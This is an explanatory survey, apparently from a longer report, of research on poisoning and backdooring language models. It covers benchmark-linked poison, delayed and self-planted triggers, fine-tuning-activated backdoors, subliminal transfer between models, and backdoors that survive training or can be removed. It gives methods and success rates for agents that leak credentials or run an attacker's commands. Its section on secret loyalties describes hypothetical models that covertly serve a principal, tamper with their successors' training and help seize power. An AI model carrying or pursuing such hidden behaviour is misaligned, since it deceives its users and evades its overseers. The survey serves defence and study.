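A worker who writes a benchmark's test questions can leave her target untested, and she may also influence what the model learns, even though test questions should stay out of training. Developers compete on benchmark scores, so they have a reason to train on anything that raises them. Some benchmarks come with their own training questions, and other people sell or publish datasets made to improve the score. Some developers have also been accused of training on the test itself.

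Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built datasets to exploit that incentive, each meant to both raise the benchmark score and plant a backdoor. They tested five scenarios, which differed in whether the attacker controlled the training data, the test or both, and in how the developer used them. They ran each scenario on three tasks and two small models. The score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked in 82% to 100% of triggered tests, at poison rates of 2% to 10%.

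In the scenario closest to a vendor's business, with a poisoned training set and an untampered benchmark, scores rose by 2 to 37 points and the backdoor worked at least 92% of the time. In one of these tests, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 taught a model to label almost any post about artificial intelligence as negative in tone. As in the doctor's scheme, the trigger was an ordinary subject with no special wording. Unlike her answers, every poisoned label was plainly wrong.

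The better scores in this scenario came from the clean examples, not the poison, and adding more poison made the gains smaller. On two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with one that had received no extra training, so almost any relevant data would have looked attractive. A developer choosing between several good datasets would have less reason to pick the poisoned one. Wu and colleagues say they didn't test whether anyone would adopt the data, and they ran each combination only once.

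Some developers have a language model paraphrase test questions and train on the results, but paraphrasing didn't reliably remove the backdoor. It almost always removed triggers made of rare words or invisible characters, but a trigger that was part of the meaning, such as the subject of the text, survived in more than 99% of cases. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after paraphrases too similar to the originals were also discarded.

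The same approach was much weaker with preference data. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models volunteer negative opinions about AI, then trained two models with DPO. One did so in 30% of tests and the other in 7%, up from 1% for both. Yet both models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. DPO teaches a model which of two answers is better, but the model may still rarely write the better one unprompted.

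### How the tasks compare

The table gives some of the smallest amounts of poisoned data that worked.

| Task | Poisoned items | Share of data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers (Souly and colleagues) | 50–90 | 0.05%–9% | Switches language in over 80% of tests |
| Comparisons, reward model only (Rando and Tramèr) | about 210 | 0.5% | Accuracy with trigger falls from 75% to 44% |
| Comparisons, finished model (Rando and Tramèr) | about 2,100 | 5% | Complies with harmful requests |
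| Problems for reinforcement learning (Guo and colleagues) | 200 | about 2% | Complies with 60%–76% of harmful requests |
| Agent sessions (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100 | 2.5% | Leaks data in 97% of tests |
| Training data for a benchmark (Wu and colleagues) | 100 | 1% | Mislabels a subject in at least 99% of tests |

These rows describe different behaviours in different models, so small gaps between them mean little. The best direct comparison comes from Guo and colleagues, who planted the same kind of safety bypass by three methods. About 50 written answers worked as well as 200 reinforcement-learning problems, and preference data gave the weakest results. But the written answers damaged the model's ordinary performance more, and the backdoor they planted generalised less well to unfamiliar kinds of harmful request.

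Tampering with written answers and agent sessions takes the fewest changes, probably because the model copies them directly. With comparisons and problems, a hired expert can influence only which of the model's own attempts are rewarded in training.

Graders are probably the easiest to check. A rubric or checking program is short, many attempts depend on it, and a developer can test it on answers already known to be right or wrong. Gaia2 tested its grader by altering correct solutions in ways that should or shouldn't matter, then checking whether the grader's verdicts changed. Problems with a definite answer are the next easiest, since a second person can solve them and read any odd instructions. A comparison takes little time to repeat, but honest judges often disagree, so one unexpected choice doesn't prove tampering. Written answers need an expert reader. Agent sessions are long, and the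 same action can be proper in one place and harmful in another, though an automatic search could still pick out some warning signs, such as data going to an unfamiliar address.

Several of the preference results assume more data than one contractor would supply. If 500 people contribute equally to a project, each provides 0.2% of the data. Supplying the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed would take 25 of them, and the 10% that Wu and colleagues used would take 50. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) flipped between 25% and 100% of the comparisons on their chosen subject. Their attacker runs the training software and so has access to everyone's labels.

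By contrast, one person could produce 100 written answers or agent sessions, or 200 problems if each is quick to write. A benchmark's companion dataset may have a single author, who controls all of it and mainly has to persuade developers to use it.

One person could also tamper effectively with preference data if the target is narrow. The doctor's 20 changed labels would be 0.02% of a set the size of the one Shi and colleagues used, but they are 20% of the comparisons about tablets for older hay-fever patients. Rando and Tramèr's result for single topics suggests that this concentration would help her, but no one has tested it on a choice between two acceptable answers.

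## Why can the effect appear only later?

The doctor's original scheme takes effect at release, so a tester can find it by comparing the model's advice across age groups. A delayed effect is harder to find because it doesn't appear, even in tests on the right subject, until some condition is met. The condition could be a particular input, more training, a certain amount of use, the arrival of a successor model, or a situation that the model classifies as suitable.

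A curator can cause only some of these delays. Supplying data is enough to plant a behaviour that depends on an input, but several of the most striking demonstrations of delay required control of the model's weights or the software around it.

### Until a particular input arrives

Most backdoors have no effect until a trigger appears. The trigger could be a phrase, a date, the path of a file that an agent opens, or the type of person asking. If the trigger is a password, the attacker controls when the effect appears. In the example of the once-weekly tablet, patients unknowingly trigger the backdoor when they mention the new product.

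A date trigger needs no action from anyone, but a model has no clock, so it must get the date from its input. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents that leaked credentials once the date reached a chosen year. The earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments also used the year as a trigger.

The trigger can come from the model itself rather than the user. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), an innocent first question leads the model to use a particular phrase in its answer. That phrase then makes the model comply when the user's next message contains a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The attack uses only training examples, in sets of 1,000 that mix ordinary and poisoned conversations. A filter that searches users' messages for trigger phrases wouldn't find any.

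The length of a conversation can also be a trigger. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to answer normally for the first eight turns and then give a fixed reply chosen by the attacker. The models gave that reply in 98% of the later turns and almost never in the earlier ones. The user doesn't have to type anything unusual, because the formatting between messages is enough for a model to detect how far the conversation has gone.

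Lu and colleagues altered the code that computes the loss, not the stored conversations, so someone who only supplies data couldn't carry out their attack as described. But the main part of the altered loss trains the model to give the attacker's reply in later turns, and a curator who wrote long conversations ending that way might well get a similar result. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, and a reviewer who read as far as the ninth answer of such a conversation would see the change.

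### Until someone trains the model further

Companies often download an open model and fine-tune it on their own data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behave normally when downloaded and misbehave after this step, even though the company's data is clean. Their method trains the model on three things at once:

*loss = λ₁ × (difference from a harmless model) + λ₂ × (loss on the planted behaviour after simulated fine-tuning) + λ₃ × (loss on the planted behaviour after random changes to the weights)*

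The first term keeps the released model looking normal. To compute the second, the attacker makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes it for 50 steps on a general dataset, and measures how close the copy comes to the planted behaviour. The attacker then adjusts the original so that the next copy comes closer. The third term helps the behaviour appear after kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker didn't simulate. The λs set the balance between the terms.

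In one experiment, the planted behaviour was inserting an advert into answers. The tampered model, a small one called Phi-2, did this in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data about code, mathematics or medicine, the rate rose to between 44% and 65%. After the same amount of training on general instructions, it was 0.6%. The attack's success therefore depends on the victim's fine-tuning data, which the attacker can't control. The tampered Phi-2 also scored below an ordinary version on six of seven standard tests, so a careful user might choose a different model.

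Gloaguen and colleagues also tampered with models so that they would comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. A tampered Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 3% of these requests before fine-tuning and 56% to 95% afterwards, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning an untampered model also raised compliance, but less, from 4% to between 11% and 43%.

Fine-tuning can trigger a planted behaviour even when nobody designed the attack to work that way. *All-in-One* (2026) describes fine-tuning a tampered Llama model on two clean datasets. With encyclopedia text, the success rates of the two planted attacks reached 71% and 93% within 100 steps, and both attacks remained active. With programming exercises, neither rate exceeded 14% at the steps reported, and both had fallen to zero by step 400.

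*Poison-then-Hide*, a November study by Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), did something similar with vision encoders, networks that turn pictures into internal descriptions for other tasks. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed when the victim retrained the whole network. One attack's success rate fell from 99% to zero because the attacker had stored the backdoor in layers they assumed the victim wouldn't retrain.

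Jin and colleagues first searched for a faint pattern that would mislead a set of simulated fine-tuned models. They trained the encoder to respond to the pattern while also learning the victim's likely task, then trained it to suppress the response before release. Clean fine-tuning brought the response back, with success rates of up to 97%. The attack therefore takes effect only after the victim fine-tunes the encoder and the pattern appears in a picture. The attacker also has to guess the victim's task and collect similar pictures. When the victim fine-tuned on a different collection of aerial images, the pattern still made one type of encoder label 87% of pictures of other things "parking lot".

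In all of these cases the attacker controls the weights and publishes the model. Neither a data vendor nor the hay-fever doctor has a comparable way to calculate how a developer's weights should move.

**Camouflaged poisoning** is an exception that does work through data. The attacker supplies poisoned examples and others that cancel them out, and the effect appears when someone removes the second group. In *ReVeil* (2025), the poisoned items carry a trigger and a wrong label, while the camouflage items carry the same trigger with random noise added and a correct label. The conflicting labels stop the classifier from relying on the trigger. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage items, and the developer does so with machine unlearning, a procedure that adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain items.

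The toy model of tablet advice shows why this can work. Suppose the doctor writes 600 answers for older patients, 300 recommending A and 300 recommending B. The formula gives a 50% chance that the model recommends A, so the model looks even-handed. If the developer later removes the answers recommending B and trains again, the chance approaches 100%.

One alternative explanation is that unlearning damages the model and causes the misbehaviour by accident. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports control experiments that test this. Unlearning the same number of random clean items lowered ordinary accuracy by a similar amount, so the loss of accuracy wasn't specific to the camouflage. A poisoned model trained without camouflage already had a high attack success rate, which supports the claim that the camouflage had been suppressing the backdoor. These results are for classifiers,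 and a contractor would also need a believable reason to withdraw exactly the right items.

### Until enough people have used it

Using a language model doesn't change its weights, so they hold no record of how many people have used it. An attack that depends on the number of past uses has to store that count outside the model.

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, a March study, added a small counting module to the file of BERT, an older language model that they used to sort texts into categories. The module counts inputs that contain the trigger. While the count is low, it hides the trigger words from the rest of the model, and once the count is high enough it forces the attacker's answer. The switch comes at:

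*number of triggered inputs = (a ÷ c)^(1/b) − 1*

The attacker chooses a, b and c. For example, a = 250,000, b = 2 and c = 1 give 499. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 500 and tested the model on four collections of text. The attack almost never succeeded before the threshold, apart from a few cases after about 400 triggers. Its success rate after the threshold was between 98.7% and 100%.

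They argue that a delay like this would let an attacker use common words as triggers, since the model could process them many times without misbehaving. Their example is a financial chatbot that gives sensible advice about a share for months, then tells everyone to buy it on the day the attacker wants to sell. The experiments, however, used rare letter combinations as triggers. By default, the counter resets whenever someone reloads the model, which would be a serious limitation in a service that restarts often or runs many copies.

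The effect can also grow in stages. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 1,800 examples to behave in four different ways, each linked to a hidden marker. A separate program, the "stage controller", counts how many of eight ordinary trigger terms have appeared and adds the matching marker to the user's message.

| Different triggers seen | Reasoning | Final answer | Intended behaviour, school mathematics |
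|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Correct | Correct | 86% |
| 3–4 | Missing a step | Correct | 96% |
| 5–6 | Wrong | Correct | 93% |
| 7–8 | Wrong | Wrong | 92% |

The last column gives the average success rate for the three models. A test that checks only final answers would miss the two middle stages, when the reasoning has already got worse.

A data supplier couldn't carry out either attack. Ding's attacker changes the model file, and Imu's attacker needs access to post-training and to the path that users' messages take into the model. A supplier could include the 1,800 examples in an ordinary data delivery, but without the controller nothing would count the triggers or add the markers.

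A model can count to some extent within a single conversation because it has access to everything said so far. The ninth-turn trigger works this way. An application that saves notes between conversations might also let a model keep a count across them, and Imu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model carried hidden information from one interaction to the next.

### Until a successor learns from the model

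Developers increasingly use one model to write training data for another. If the first model favours tablet A, some of the medical answers it writes will recommend A, and the next model may learn the preference by imitation. A developer who suspected this could remove every answer about hay fever, but that might not be enough because of subliminal learning.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists containing only numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists came to favour owls too. The same happened with harmful tendencies.

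This happens partly because the teacher and student usually begin as the same model. The change that made the teacher favour owls also slightly altered which numbers it tends to write. Training the student to imitate those numbers shifts its weights in a similar direction, which also affects its answers about owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this, under certain conditions, for models that share their starting weights, but how the traits pass between large models is still unclear. Nature Asia's summary of the work also notes that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits.

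More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student, though imperfectly. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The student then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students attempted to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

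Both of those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A dataset of ordinary text contains only the tokens the teacher produced, which carry less information. In a text-only version of the French experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained on 4.5 million lists.

Subliminal learning is much weaker when the teacher and student are different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals.

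Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran a much larger set of experiments with small models and did find transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually slight. Among runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

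The training method matters too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared in their tests when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so full fine-tuning isn't a complete defence.

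Ordinary text seems to carry traits between models better than numbers do. For the attack called *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues told a Gemma model to love a chosen subject while writing short answers to general questions, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. They trained other models on 20,000 of the remaining answers. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded 96% of the time in a Qwen model, 74% in a Llama model and 6% in a newer Gemma model. The rate was 0% in models trained on clean answers. However, all the training data for the three attacked models came from the original Gemma model, and the effect weakens as that model's share of the data falls. The researchers also made a version of the attack that stayed inactive until the user gave a password.

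A maker of synthetic data could therefore attempt this with data alone, by giving its own model a hidden preference and selling the text that model writes. The doctor writes her answers herself, so her bias would first have to take hold in the developer's model, and the developer would then have to use that model to train the next one. A hidden transfer would be more likely if both models were built from the same pretrained model, but nobody has shown that a slight preference for one of two good tablets can be passed on this way.

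### Until the model judges that the moment is right

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that made the model.

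*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes two ways in which such loyalties vary. A loyalty may become active only after a password, or the model may look for opportunities in every conversation. Once the loyalty is active, the model may take one fixed action or choose whatever would help the principal most. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is much like an ordinary backdoor, but if it is broad in both, the attacker doesn't have to foresee when the model will act or what it will do.

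Suppose the maker of tablet A wanted this kind of loyalty. The model might give patients balanced advice for two years, then favour the company when a hospital asks for help with its purchasing rules. The training examples would not have to mention hospital purchasing, but the model would have to recognise the opportunity and decide that the benefit outweighed the risk of discovery.

A released model has shown undisclosed favour towards a particular person. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows what such favour can look like, but there is no evidence that anyone planted it.

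The main argument for taking the broad version seriously is that AI systems doing AI research could pass hidden loyalties on to later models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at this research. A loyal model that helped to build its successor could tamper with the training so that the successor shared its loyalty, and the successor could do the same, so the attacker would need to succeed only once. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this chain could reach military systems, which would then seize power for the person they were loyal to. It considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk because, unlike an outside curator, they could order their AI workforce to do this without any other person knowing.

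A data supplier may well be unable to produce a broad loyalty. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which links a condition to a response, a broad loyalty has to shape decisions in situations that the examples never covered. Training might instead produce something cruder, such as open praise for the principal, which would reveal the attack. The loyalty would also have to last through any later training.

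However, a capable model has already learned a lot about well-known governments and companies, including their aims, and has been trained on many examples of people quietly promoting an interest. The poisoned data might only need to connect this knowledge to the model's own behaviour. Draganov and colleagues point to earlier work in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to take on his persona, which suggests that a model can infer a whole character from individual facts.

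Playing a character when prompted is far from patiently pursuing someone's interests across many separate tasks. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, such as those in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether current methods can create models that choose when to act or what to do. Dubiński and colleagues wanted to test whether secret loyalties pass from teacher to student, but found such loyalties too difficult to produce and measure reliably, so they used the French backdoor and the chess cheating as substitutes.

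### Why tests at delivery can miss it

| The effect appears after | Who or what ends the delay | Evidence | Is supplying data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular input | The attacker, an ordinary user or a date | Many experiments with language models | Usually, but the ninth-turn attack altered training code |
| More training, or deletion of data | The developer or a later user | Gloaguen and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; *ReVeil* | No for the fine-tuning attacks, which need the weights; yes for camouflage, if someone deletes it |
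| Accumulated use | The people who use the model | Ding and colleagues; Imu and colleagues | No, something outside the weights has to count |
| Training of a successor | The developer who trains on model-written data | Cloud and colleagues; Dubiński and colleagues | Yes for a supplier of model-written data, but transfer between different models is often weak |
| The model's own judgement | The model | Narrow loyalties only | Yes for narrow loyalties; unknown for broad ones |

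A developer that tests a model before accepting it usually asks a large number of questions and looks for bad answers. If each question has a probability δ of exposing the behaviour, then:

*chance that n questions all miss it = (1 − δ)ⁿ*

If an immediate effect shows up in one question out of 100, a test of 300 questions has about a 95% chance of exposing it. If the trigger occurs in only one question out of 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 questions for the same chance. These figures assume that the tester recognises the behaviour whenever it appears, but no one can recognise it from a single answer recommending tablet A.

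Asking more questions hardly helps if the event that ends the delay hasn't happened yet. A tester could send Ding's trigger to the model 300 times and see almost nothing. A test of Phi-2 before fine-tuning would show the advert in about three of 1,000 answers, and someone testing Lu's models with eight-turn conversations would find nothing wrong. Lu and colleagues point out that longer conversations cost more to run and inspect, so a tester with a fixed budget who uses them has to cover fewer subjects.

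A developer who buys data from a vendor has even less to test at delivery, because the model that will learn from the data doesn't exist yet. The developer can read the doctor's answers, or train a small trial model on them and question it, but the trial model would give even-handed answers until someone mentioned a once-weekly tablet.

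## Does the change survive later training, and can it be removed?

The doctor's delayed scheme works only if the preference for tablet A survives any training the developer does before the once-weekly form reaches pharmacies. In experiments, planted behaviour often survives later training, at least partly. But developers can remove it, most reliably when they know the trigger or which data to throw away.

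### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

Training corrects the errors a model makes on the examples it is trained on. Without the trigger, a backdoored model makes no unusual errors, so clean data gives training nothing to correct. In the toy model of tablet advice, training on a million answers about younger patients would not change the extra leaning towards A that the doctor added for older ones.

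In a real network, where different subjects share the same weights, clean training can disturb a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one small training step:

*backdoor loss afterwards ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (g_b · g_c)*

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably misbehaves on the trigger. The learning rate is η, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients are unrelated, their dot product is zero and a clean training step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If the product is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step unintentionally strengthens it.

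The product was negative for the ordinary backdoors that Zhan and colleagues measured, and clean training did weaken them. The researchers trained three Qwen coding models to send a file of credentials to an attacker whenever the code they were working on contained a certain comment. The team then fine-tuned each model on clean data for 3,000 updates, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

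| Model size (weights) | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the effect that remained after fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues found much the same with their backdoored base model. In a second test, with the trigger placed early in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 triggered tests, so the rise could be due to chance.

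Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on how firmly the model has learned it. When Zhan and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning in those with the weakest link between trigger and behaviour, and up to 95% of the time in those with the strongest. However, the tampering also cut the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop any developer would notice.

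### What wears it down

One reason a backdoor can fade is that a model's weights move as it learns other tasks, which can weaken the link between trigger and behaviour along with ordinary skills. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a small Qwen model with a backdoor in its classification of film reviews. Further training on mathematics and programming cut the attack success rate to 67% and accuracy on the reviews to 81%. When the researchers mixed clean reviews into the later training, accuracy recovered to 88% and the attack success rate to 100%. Developers use this kind of replay to stop models forgetting, and it can preserve a backdoor for the same reason. The researchers had designed this attack to last, so an ordinary one would probably fade faster.

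The amount of clean training matters too. Souly and colleagues nearly erased a backdoor with 100,000 clean examples, but a short run may have no effect. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues trained a backdoored Llama model for 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, and its backdoors worked as well as before. Zhan and colleagues weakened their backdoor further with extra fine-tuning on the same clean data, but did not eliminate it.

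Clean data weakens a backdoor fastest when it overlaps with the trigger. In the doctor's original scheme, later even-handed answers about older hay-fever patients would overlap in this way. Her delayed version avoids the overlap only until the once-weekly tablet goes on sale. People will then write about the tablet, and models trained on their writing should gradually lose the preference.

### Earlier evidence of persistence

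In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code, then applied the usual safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. But *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data, and it isn't clear that a real attacker would have that kind of access.

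Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore poisoned pretraining itself. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and followed this with clean fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four attacks separately:

- **Gibberish.** The trigger made finished models produce nonsense in up to 100% of tests, and the attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%.
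- **Leaking the prompt.** The trigger made models repeat text they had received earlier. In models above 1 billion weights, this extracted more than a handwritten request did from clean models.
- **Changed preferences.** Models came to favour one product over another, or one false fact over the truth, with no trigger at all.
- **Harmful requests.** This attack failed. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, although their answers often fell apart.

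The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn the last behaviour properly. Another possible reason is that the safety training competed much more directly with this attack than with the one that produced gibberish, because the training included many harmful requests with acceptable answers.

The changed preferences are closest to what the doctor wants, but the evidence conflicts on whether they survive later training. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed most of a similar preference. In the experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the effect lasted. It probably helped that they wrote their poison as conversations and tested the same pairs of products in new wording. They also compared the probabilities of two prepared answers and did not test what the model would recommend unprompted.

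### Backdoors that reach a finished agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, released in October 2026, followed a more dangerous behaviour through a longer sequence of training. The researchers wanted an agent with command-line access to a user's computer to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

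Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. All training after pretraining was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 comparisons and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. One kind of trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request.

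The team ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. They argue that this is fair because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The last column of the table gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded. All figures are averages over three training runs at a poison rate of 0.1%.

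| Trigger | Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempt, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
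| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A model fresh from pretraining can't yet follow the conversation format used in the test, so the test can't measure what it has learned until fine-tuning teaches it that format. The jump after fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. The later training stages changed little.

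The choice of measure matters most for the rare string. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, then 32 attempts would succeed at least once on 44% of prompts:

*1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44*

The actual figure was 10.5%. The trigger must therefore have worked on about one attempt in six for a minority of prompts, and never for the rest. Retrying would help this attacker less than one might expect from the 32-attempt measure.

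Success rose with model size for both triggers, but the team tested only three sizes, and chance had a large effect. With the ordinary path, the final success rates of the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84%. The team expects much larger models to be at least as vulnerable but couldn't afford to test any.

Normal use would not have exposed the backdoor. On 300 ordinary requests for commands, the poisoned agents issued the malicious one in 0.0% of attempts. On versions of the test prompts without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.06%. Models trained on clean data never issued the malicious command, even when the trigger was present. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After reinforcement learning, the poisoned models chose the right command program 67.2% of the time,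 compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

All these results come from documents that stated the rule in prose, as if it were a fact about how some software works. The researchers also tried imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, but these worked far less well. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, the success rate with the ordinary path was 92.7% for stated rules and 3.2% for conversations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

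The researchers suggest that a poisoned dialogue teaches the model a way of replying, which thousands of clean dialogues later overwrite. A stated rule may last longer because the model treats it as true, and clean training on how to be a good agent never contradicts it. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the argument about overlap, since clean conversations look much more like poisoned conversations than like poisoned prose.

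**How much poison.** The headline results needed a great deal of text:

*0.1% of 100 billion tokens = 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents*

*0.0005% of 100 billion tokens = 500,000 tokens, or 2,500 documents*

At the lower rate, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a finished 4-billion-parameter agent, or about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts, from one training run. Another run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise. The attack failed with 250 documents in all five configurations that the team tried, although that amount was enough to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A hired expert who writes 300 answers would contribute far fewer than 500,000 documents, but her answers would enter at fine-tuning, where attacks have needed far fewer examples.

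### Training the behaviour away

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually remove the behaviour quickly, and one who doesn't still has several options. *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor when the training isn't aimed at the trigger. This result doesn't support the common claim that nobody can remove a backdoor once a model has learned it, though people usually cite it as evidence.

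A developer can fine-tune the model further on clean data without knowing anything about the attack. This takes another training run, and the model may lose some of its other skills. The effect on the planted behavior ranges from none to almost complete removal, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the behavior remains.

**Adversarial training** means finding inputs that make the model misbehave, then training it to respond properly to them. This takes little training when the trigger is known. Bouger and colleagues added the trigger to 1% of their training samples and left the normal text after it, so the model learned to ignore it. Twenty steps were enough to suppress the behaviour, which with their settings means about 200 samples containing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes editing the weights directly instead, but that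 method also assumes a known trigger.

Adversarial training can backfire if the testers find only inputs that resemble the trigger. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the *Sleeper Agents* results suggest that this training may teach a model to recognise its real trigger more exactly. The model would then pass the tests while keeping the backdoor.

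A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a **decoy backdoor** with a trigger of its own choosing, then train the decoy away in the hope of removing the unknown backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) sets out this method on the grounds that different backdoors can change a model's internal activity in similar ways.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can also suppress others, but not consistently. They put eight backdoors of four types into their models and removed one at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French. Backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so a real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the decoy.

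Huang and colleagues tested the method in 115 experiments on agents built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original backdoors made the agents delete files, transfer money or do similar damage. Planting the decoy alone erased about 56% of these backdoors. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the decoy's behaviour instead. Training the decoy away then brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of the 40 cases that the team reports in detail. When an attacker had planted several backdoors together, planting the decoy erased only about 36% of them, but training it away still removed most of the rest.

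The method works without a clean copy of the model or any information about the attack. It requires two rounds of fine-tuning and slightly lowers ordinary performance, by about 4 percentage points in one version. The researchers still found traces of the original trigger inside a treated model, although the model no longer acted on it. Nobody knows whether later training could revive the behaviour from these traces.

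### Poison-to-poison defence

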